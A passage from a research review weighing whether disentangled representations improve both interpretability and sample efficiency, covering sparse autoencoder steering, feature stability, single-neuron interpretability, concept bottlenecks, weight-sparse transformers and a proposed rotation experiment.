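Wang and colleagues then looked for features that steer well by amplifying one feature at a time and measuring how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens changed. Keeping the features with the largest effect raised the average steering score for Gemma-2-2B from 0.13 to 0.33 out of 2 and at least doubled the scores for the other two models. The gain from this selection was almost uncorrelated with legibility (τ = −0.07).

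From this they concluded that legibility is irrelevant to steering for the most effective features, but their measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion. They correlated legibility with each autoencoder's percentage gain over its earlier score. An autoencoder that rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and one that rises from 0.1 to 0.2 have both gained 100%, though the first still steers twice as well. Legibility could therefore be unrelated to the gain and still correlate with a higher final score.

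Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that bad labels caused the poor results on AxBench. Feature labels usually come from language models that look at examples of what activates a feature. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post with its topics. For every feature and tag, they checked how well the share of a post's tokens that activate the feature predicts the tag, and kept the 50 best matches that passed a further filter. They then tuned the steering strength separately for each feature.

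In several forums, the selected features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as the benchmark reported for LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a small set of added weights. Prompting still worked better, so the paper's subtitle, which says that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines, should be read narrowly. The benchmark also tested LoRA on different concepts, many of them harder targets than forum tags such as "baseball". Prompting improved with the new labels too. Jørgensen and Hansen answer that easier labels alone would not explain why features mostly closed the gap with prompts in including the concept. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model, more useful for checking what a feature means than for products.

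Unlike Wang and colleagues, they found that sparsity made little difference. Matching features to tags based on what activates them was enough to find features that steer the model, even without filtering features by their effect on the output. So a feature can be both interpretable and useful for steering when its description is good. But the good descriptions came from large numbers of labelled posts, so this is not evidence that sparse features reduce the number of labels needed.

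A feature's effect depends on what the rest of the model does with it. In preliminary findings published in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour. A description based on what activates a feature omits those connections.

### Features that depend on the random seed

People can learn to interpret a set of features only if the same features recur across training runs. Delisle and Tan (2026) report in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that Paulo and Belrose found only 30% of features were shared between two autoencoders trained on the same activations of Llama-3-8B with different random seeds. In five models, Delisle and Tan found that the features that mattered most to the model were less stable than randomly chosen ones. They ranked features by how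 much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. Of the top 50, between 43 and 48 on average had no counterpart in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of a random 50.

They trace this to massive activations, which are enormous values that a few entries of the activation vector take on certain tokens, largely regardless of the text. In the middle layers of the models they tested, these values put 70% to 99.9% of all the variation along a single direction. Suppose the signal is 10 units long and its direction is (1, 0). One feature with that direction reproduces it, but so do two features with the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each at strength 8.3, because their second components cancel. If both solutions fit within the limit on active features, an autoencoder constrained only by that limit does not favor the first, so which one it learns depends on the random seed. Removing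 one feature of the pair leaves (5, −6.7). This halves the signal and adds a large spurious component, so the removed feature looks vital although it corresponds to nothing in the model.

The same direction distorts the usual measure of quality, the share of variance explained. An autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. When Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training and added it back after, the share of the 50 most important features that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. Across all features, though, the share that recurred stayed between 44% and 68%.

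Massive activations are unlikely to explain the disappointing probing and steering results. Most of those results come from Gemma-2 models, where the single direction is less dominant and 87% to 92% of the top 50 recurred even without the correction.

More training data makes a sparse autoencoder's features more repeatable but barely changes their scores on the usual tests. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. On Gemma-2-2B, 2% of features strictly matched the reference at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million. Yet reconstruction and the accuracy of single-feature probes were close to the reference's, and automatic descriptions sometimes predicted activations better when the autoencoder was trained on less data. A feature can therefore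 be easy to describe and useful to a probe even if another training run would not find it.

Delisle and Tan also cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that unstable features often don't recur individually across runs, but the subspaces they span largely do. This is the same ambiguity as between the aligned and the rotated code. For example, one run might find the directions for colour and size, and another might find the same plane with its axes turned. A probe that can use both features would lose little, but the names a person gave to the first pair would be useless for the second.

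### Single neurons reconsidered

Neurons belong to the model itself, so everyone who studies it finds the same ones. Each neuron in the model's MLP layers computes one number, multiplies it by a fixed vector, and adds the result to the activations that pass from layer to layer. The network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons among themselves would change what the model computes. By contrast, the activations passed between layers probably have no such preferred axes. If neurons were interpretable, language models would have acquired interpretable axes without any training for disentanglement.

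In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neural networks are already clean. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to establish the opposing view. The essay reinterprets that view's best-known example, a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects pointed, V-shaped outlines, since it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push it the other way. A neuron in a language model responds to "iy", then to "diy" and then to "do it yourself". These meanings are related, and the chain looks arbitrary only to someone who sees just its two ends.

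A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and found that about 90% had one main job, roughly 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, Cammarata's team at OpenAI interpreted 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, but Zvi Mowshowitz warned in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. The new estimate for GPT-2 XL is that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The AI tools that help to interpret neurons had also improved since 2023.

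The disagreement is largely about what counts as one meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and was one of Kantamneni's co-authors, thinks the essay's standard is too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. "Pointed things" is one concept to a person who has seen all the examples, but someone who had seen only the cats would not have predicted the cars. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), takes up this point and also tests whether descriptions of neurons predict how they will fire. It concludes that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely.

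In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap avoid part of the dispute by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the text concerns the Gospel writer and when it concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The neuron is polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but it contributes the same thing in both cases. An automatic description of what activates it does not mention "John". Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

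Some neurons do mix concepts, however. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, published in October 2026, studies transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but imitate what an MLP layer does to its input. Many of their features were essentially single neurons. But when Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it used three polysemantic neurons in one layer and no dedicated "red" neuron. The transcoder combined two to four neurons into features that represented only red. The extra training was worthwhile in this case because it found interpretable directions that no single neuron provided.

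Readable neurons can also save labels in a way that none of the probing experiments tested. If a neuron's description shows that it responds to threats, someone can use it to detect threats without any training examples. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap had an AI agent or a simple search pick neurons this way, then used them to find harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering the models with the neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods.

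## Studies that measure both benefits together

Few studies measure both benefits on the same models, which is necessary to find out whether the benefits share a cause. Most of the studies that come close use a proxy for at least one benefit, such as a computed score instead of a test of whether people can interpret the model, or final accuracy instead of the number of examples the model needs.

### A correlation between two scores

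Recommender systems predict what a person will watch, buy or read next from earlier choices. In *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?* (2025), Dervishaj, Ruotsalo and colleagues trained five such models on four data sets, including film ratings and children's books. Training encourages separate factors in two of the models, β-VAE and MacridVAE, but not in PureSVD, a simple matrix factorisation.

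Disentanglement correlated with two interpretability scores across models and data sets, with coefficients between 0.51 and 0.95. It had no consistent relation to recommendation accuracy. The correlation with accuracy was significant when the analysis allowed for differences between models, but disappeared when it allowed for differences between data sets. On the Yelp data, for example, PureSVD had the most disentangled representation (0.30, against 0.22 for MacridVAE), but MacridVAE scored about twice as high for ranking items (0.065 against 0.030, on a scale from 0 to 1).

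The interpretability scores come from the same classifiers as the disentanglement scores, which complicates the apparent evidence for separate causes, with disentanglement improving legibility but not affecting performance. For each factor, boosted trees predict from a user's code whether the factor applies to that user. DCI disentanglement uses the trees' own importance value for each number in the code. For the interpretability scores, Dervishaj and colleagues estimated importance for the same trees with two other methods, LIME and SHAP, then measured how much the importance profiles differ between factors.

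In the aligned code of colour and size, the colour classifier uses only the first number and the size classifier only the second. Their profiles are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which differ as much as possible, so the interpretability score is 1. In the rotated code, both profiles are (½, ½), so the score is 0. DCI disentanglement also gives the aligned code 1 and the rotated code 0. The interpretability score and DCI disentanglement therefore tend to rise and fall together whether or not anyone can read the code, and the study had no human participants.

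The disentanglement scores are also low and hard to reproduce. None of the five models averaged above 0.30 on any data set, so the comparison includes no well-disentangled representation. An earlier paper reported 0.745 for β-VAE on the film ratings, while the new study gives 0.19 in one place and 0.13 in another. The accuracy figures come from full training sets, so they don't measure how well the models learn from few examples.

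### Predicting through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts from an image, such as "red" and "sphere", and then predicts the label from those concepts alone, usually with a linear layer. People can see which concepts led to a decision and correct any that are wrong. Testing these models should therefore show whether a readable representation also helps a model learn.

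Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared standard models, which learn concepts from human annotations, with cheaper models that get their concept labels from a vision-language model. The table shows the standard model and one of the cheaper models, LF-CBM. The label score is F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

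| Images | Model | Label score | DCI disentanglement | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3DShapes | Standard | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| 3DShapes | LF-CBM | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| CelebA (faces) | Standard | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| CelebA (faces) | LF-CBM | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| CUB (birds) | Standard | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| CUB (birds) | LF-CBM | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

The model with badly mixed concepts predicted labels almost as well as the standard one, and on faces it did better. Concept leakage, the extra information that a named concept can carry, helps to explain this. In one illustration, a model that predicts whether a celebrity is male stores the name of a basketball team on the person's shirt under the concept "young". To measure leakage, Debole and colleagues gave a linear classifier only the few concepts least related to the label. If the classifier does better with the model's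 concept values than with the true ones, the model's values must contain extra information. Even the standard models, trained on human annotations, had leakage scores of 0.10 to 0.41.

A long list of concepts makes the problem worse. Earlier papers on the cheaper models reported higher accuracy on birds, but they used up to ten thousand concepts written by a language model. Accuracy fell with the 112 expert concepts. Debole and colleagues suspect that a long enough list leaks information about the label even when the concepts are meaningless or random.

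The study trained on fixed sets of 4,800 to 48,000 images, so it does not test learning from few examples. The 3DShapes task was to detect a red pill, which depends on two of 42 concepts. In theory, a sparse learner would need about 6 examples (2 × ln 21) for this task, compared with 42 for a learner that fits every weight. But the standard model's final layer had no sparsity penalty, so it would learn equally well from a rotated copy of the concepts. The concepts must also be labeled first, which takes about two million values for 48,000 images and 42 concepts. A bottleneck can reduce the total number of labels only if many later tasks use the same concepts.

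Leakage would also complicate any experiment with small training sets. If a bottleneck model learned a new task from ten images, its advantage could come from the named concepts or from other information that leaked into their predicted values. Training a second classifier on the true concept values of the same ten images would show how much the concepts themselves contribute.

### Transformers with few connections

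In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. With so few connections per neuron, a model cannot easily spread a concept across many neurons.

The study measured legibility with 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. The circuit for each task is what remained after deleting as much of the network as possible while keeping the error on that task below a set limit. The sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those of a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. The circuit for closing strings had 12 nodes and 9 connections.

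Small size is only a proxy for legibility, and a second result tests legibility more directly. One circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by detecting opening brackets and averaging the signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute the average and cause the model to miss the nesting. The model did fail in this way, as did dense models of similar capability. They could therefore predict new behaviour from reading the circuit, which few of the studies of legibility attempt. However, they interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day's work.

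Gao and colleagues found that making a network of fixed size sparser gave smaller circuits but a higher loss. Adding neurons while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improved both, so sparse connections raised legibility and capability together only when the network also grew. They measured capability as loss on ordinary code and did not test how many examples a new task requires. They describe the sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

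Whether sparsity makes circuits smaller also depends on whether one counts weights or nodes. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from an image classifier after training and extracted the circuit behind its decision for each of 100 classes. The pruned models' circuits had about a third and a ninth as many weights as the original's, respectively, but slightly more nodes. The original's circuits used 15.0% of all nodes, and the pruned models' used 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more. A network with fewer connections per neuron will have circuits with fewer connections even if those circuits include just as many nodes. Zhang's result does not contradict Gao's, because Gao's networks were sparse during training and Zhang's became sparse afterwards. But it casts doubt on sparsity by itself as the cause of simpler computation.

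### Noise that favours separate wiring

Noise can also lead a network to develop separate channels. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) trained networks with four inputs and four outputs, where each output was a different curved function of one input. The simplest solution keeps four separate channels, but ordinary training finds networks that mix the inputs in early layers and unmix them later, which solve the task equally well.

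Adding noise of constant size to every neuron did not change this, but when the noise grew with a neuron's activity, as it does in brain cells, the network developed four separate channels. The two codes for colour and size show why the kind of noise matters. The downstream error from noise is the sum, over neurons, of each neuron's noise variance multiplied by the sum of its squared outgoing weights. In both codes, each neuron's squared outgoing weights add up to 1, so constant noise of variance 1 causes an error of 2 in both. With Poisson-like noise, the variance is proportional to the activity. For a red object of middling size, the error is then 1 in the aligned code, (1, 0), and 1.41 in the rotated code, (0.71, 0.71).

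This favours the aligned code only for objects that are unusual in one respect at a time. For an object that is both red and large, the aligned code's error is 2 and the other code's is 1.41. Qian and colleagues found that a linear network developed separate channels when Poisson-like noise acted on its inputs and only one input was nonzero at a time. With ordinary inputs, separate channels appeared in networks with nonlinear neurons. Like the diagonal noise of a VAE, this noise breaks a symmetry that would otherwise leave the axes undetermined.

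Another experiment resembles the rotated code even more closely. The outputs depended on a 45-degree rotation of two of the inputs, so no input on its own had the right form. When the researchers replaced the noise with an equivalent penalty on weights and activity, the network undid the rotation in its first layer and kept four separate channels in later layers.

The number of training points needed to discover the channels rose exponentially with the number of inputs. The researchers estimate that if learning one function of one input takes *m* points, finding *D* separate channels takes on the order of *D*·*m<sup>D</sup>*. With *m* = 10 and *D* = 4, that is 40,000 points, while a learner given the channels in advance would need about 10. Separate channels therefore did not reduce the data needed to learn the original task.

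The gains in generalisation come from other networks, which Qian and colleagues built with separate channels from the start. They trained networks to learn a bell-shaped function of two inputs on half of a disc, the two quarters where both inputs have the same sign, and tested them on the other half. The modular network's error was nearly as low on the unseen half as on the training half. A fully connected network did much worse, and so did one with the same narrow shape but a fully connected first layer. Each channel's output followed the correct curve up to scale and offset, so the parts were interpretable, at least to researchers who knew the function. In 2 or 3 of 20 runs, the modular network learned a different function that fitted the training half but failed on the other half, and the averages exclude those runs.

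This comes closest to showing both benefits in one network. The networks that became modular through noise withstood noise better, and the networks built to be modular generalised from partial data, but nobody has shown that modularity acquired in training brings the same generalisation. The task also has the structure that the built-in channels were designed for.

### Networks that draw the same picture

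Kumar and colleagues compare pairs of networks that produce the same image but have very different internal organisation. They hypothesise that ordinary training splits one idea into several disconnected pieces (fractured) and ties unrelated ideas together (entangled). In the bred network that draws a skull, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, while in the copy trained by gradient descent it appears only at the output, after twelve layers.

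Kumar and colleagues tested whether the copy contains the same clean features, only along rotated axes. They viewed the network along its principal components and changed many weights at once in random directions, which favour no particular axes. The copy still looked disorganised, while the bred skull still varied in meaningful ways, so the difference between the two networks is more than a difference in axis alignment. They argued that this difference would affect learning and generalisation, but did not measure those effects.

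Two papers in November 2026 began to test them. Lehman and Stanley, whose comparison of forgetting is described earlier, also directly changed how ordinary networks were organised. In one experiment, they trained a network to draw a butterfly, adding a penalty for treating mirror-image points differently. They then removed the penalty and repeatedly retrained the network on part of the picture. Over 20 runs, it forgot an average of 47% less than a network trained without the penalty. A penalty for the wrong symmetry, top to bottom, made the network forget more than having no penalty.

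Both penalties constrain the network, but only the one that fits the image helps, which suggests that constraint alone doesn't explain the benefit. In another control that supports this, Lehman and Stanley added spare neurons to the bred networks without changing the image, and forgetting rose with every addition. Retraining apparently built new, disorganised features out of the free capacity. These experiments measured resistance to forgetting, though, and no one tested whether the symmetric networks were easier to interpret.

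Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tried to produce well-organised representations without knowing the regularity in advance. They trained a second, small network to compress the main network's activations to two or four numbers and reconstruct them, and added the reconstruction error to the main network's loss. Irregular activations are hard to compress, so this loss penalises them. The small network trains only on the cases it already reconstructs best, because otherwise it would adapt to the irregular ones.

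The extra loss made many hidden units more symmetric in networks that draw the butterfly. The researchers judged the improvement by eye, and it varied with the random seed. They measured learning with a two-layer Transformer trained on half of the 9,312 possible problems in division modulo 97. Such networks memorise their training problems quickly but solve the others only much later, a delay known as grokking. With ordinary weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the network took a median of 98,000 steps to solve 99% of the unseen problems. The extra loss cut that to between 8,000 and 48,000 steps, depending on the version of the loss.

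All versions trained on the same problems, so the faster ones saved training steps rather than examples. The results on legibility and learning also come from different networks, one that draws a butterfly and one that does division. Some of the speed-up does not require a model of good organisation. For the versions that compress a whole layer at once, even a small network with fixed random weights cut the median to 33,000 and 41,000 steps, perhaps because any narrow bottleneck discourages the model from memorising a separate answer for each problem.

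Some versions compress each unit's activity separately, so they depend on the choice of axes. Versions that compress a whole layer depend on it much less, because the compressing network can largely absorb a rotation. For the activations of ordinary neurons, the whole-layer version was faster (31,000 steps against 48,000), but for attention weights, the per-unit version was faster (8,000 against 13,000). Regular units helped, but these figures give no consistent evidence that the regularity has to be in single units. Lehman and Stanley co-wrote all three papers on this hypothesis, so tests by other groups would be valuable.

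### What each candidate cause predicts

Some possible shared causes, such as axis alignment and informativeness, are properties of the finished code. Others, such as diverse data and training on many tasks, are features of the training and can help only by changing the code. Sparsity can be either. The table shows what we would expect to see if each were the shared cause, and what should happen if the finished code were rotated.

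| Candidate | Learning | Reading and editing | After a rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axis alignment | fewer examples, for sparse learners on sparse tasks | each number has one meaning | both benefits disappear |
| Informativeness | better results for every learner | no factor is missing from the code | both survive |
| Sparsity | fewer examples where few features matter | short lists of features, small circuits | both disappear, because the rotated code is dense |
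| Diverse data | correct answers on new combinations | edits along known directions also work on new inputs | both survive |
| Many tasks | fewer examples on new tasks with the same factors | depends on how many factors each task uses | depends on the same thing |

The puzzle experiments of Nai and colleagues suggest that informativeness is the strongest candidate explanation for the sample-efficiency results. It is a poor explanation for interpretability, because the aligned and rotated codes are equally informative but not equally easy to interpret. The concept bottleneck results support the same conclusion, since label scores barely changed while the quality of the concepts fell sharply.

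To account for both benefits, sparsity would need to increase them together. In Gao's experiments, increasing sparsity at a fixed network size improved one and reduced the other, and pruning did not make Zhang's circuits simpler. Sparse connections, sparse activations and sparse tasks are also different, so evidence for one does not apply to the others. The case for diverse data rests on linear factoring, which emerges as training covers more combinations. Linear factoring would explain why models succeed on new combinations and can be edited cleanly along a known direction, but not why individual numbers in the representation would be readable.

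Many-task training seems like an obvious common cause of both benefits. A representation that has to serve a hundred tasks must contain every factor that any of them uses, in a form that a simple readout can extract. A new task built from the same factors should then need few examples. Qian and colleagues also cite earlier work in which networks trained on several tasks became more modular as their performance improved.

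But training on many tasks cannot by itself determine the axes of the code. If every task has its own linear readout with no penalty or an L2 penalty, rotating the code and the readouts together leaves the loss unchanged, however many tasks there are. To identify the axes, Lachapelle and colleagues also needed tasks that each used few factors and a penalty that favoured sparse readouts. Training on many tasks should therefore make a code easier to learn from in general, but easier to read only if each task uses few factors and the training exploits this.

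### An experiment that would decide

Most of the evidence that the two benefits share a cause is correlational. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that such evidence cannot support claims about the effects of an intervention. In their example, a classifier predicts whether a language model will refuse a request from the activations at one layer. This shows that refusal is decodable at that layer, but not that altering the layer would change the refusals, because something earlier in the network might cause both the activations and the refusals. They ask researchers to state the exact quantity they want to know, the intervention that would reveal it, and the explanations they cannot distinguish with their evidence.

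To test both benefits of disentanglement together, a study can rotate a representation, which changes only how its information is arranged across dimensions, and measure how sample efficiency and interpretability change. Lachapelle and colleagues measured the effect on sample efficiency in simulation, but the effect on interpretability has not been measured on the same representations.

Measuring both benefits in one study is difficult because alignment saves a noticeable number of examples only when the code is long, while people can manage only about five sliders. An artificial scene with 20 objects would satisfy both requirements if each object had five numerical properties (hue from blue to red, brightness, size, and horizontal and vertical position). The aligned code would then have 100 numbers, each representing one property of one object. To make the rotated code, the experimenter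 would mix each object's five numbers with a random rotation. The decoder would undo the rotation before drawing, so both codes would produce the same images.

The learner gets all 100 numbers and a task that depends on two properties, such as the hue of one object and the size of another. The rule uses 2 numbers in the aligned code and generally 10 in the rotated code, five for each object. Ignoring constants, the formula for sparse learners gives about 8 examples for the aligned code (2 × ln 50) and 23 for the rotated one (10 × ln 10). A ridge regression should do equally well on both. If it does not, the codes differ in something other than their arrangement.

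Human participants get the five sliders of a single object. They see an image and a slider, and choose which of four new images will appear if the slider moves one step. This tests prediction directly, and participants can't succeed by nudging a slider until a percentage stops rising. Each participant should work with only one of the codes, assigned at random. If success rates vary between people as much as in the study by Ross and colleagues, detecting a 10-point difference takes roughly 100 people per group, compared with the 15 in that study.

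Two more codes would separate the effect of how a code arranges information from the effect of how much information it contains. The experimenter adds noise of equal strength in every direction to the aligned code, then makes a rotated copy of the noisy code. The noise removes the same amount of information from both arrangements. If alignment is the shared cause, rotation should hurt both the sparse learner and the readers, with or without noise, and smaller rotations should hurt less. If informativeness is the shared cause, noise should hurt both and rotation should hurt neither. If rotation hurts only one of them, the benefits have different causes.

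The same test can then show how a training method works. Suppose encoders trained on 100 tasks learn new tasks from fewer examples than encoders trained on five. If the gap remains after rotating both kinds of code, the extra tasks helped by adding information or making it easier to extract. If the gap closes, they helped by aligning the axes. A similar comparison would work for diverse data and for the extra losses of Sheppard and colleagues. These comparisons need a control for everything else the training changes. In Zhang's experiments, further training without pruning altered the scores for neurons and features about as much as pruning did.

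A fair objection to the design is that the experimenter chose a learner and a reading task that both depend on the axes, so it may seem inevitable that both do worse after rotation. The test would be less one-sided with an additional group of participants who get the rotated code, but with sliders along directions that a probe has found from labelled examples. If 30 labels are enough to make those sliders as predictable as the aligned ones, then alignment is worth about 30 labels to a reader. The learner's saving is also measured in labels, so the two benefits could be compared directly.
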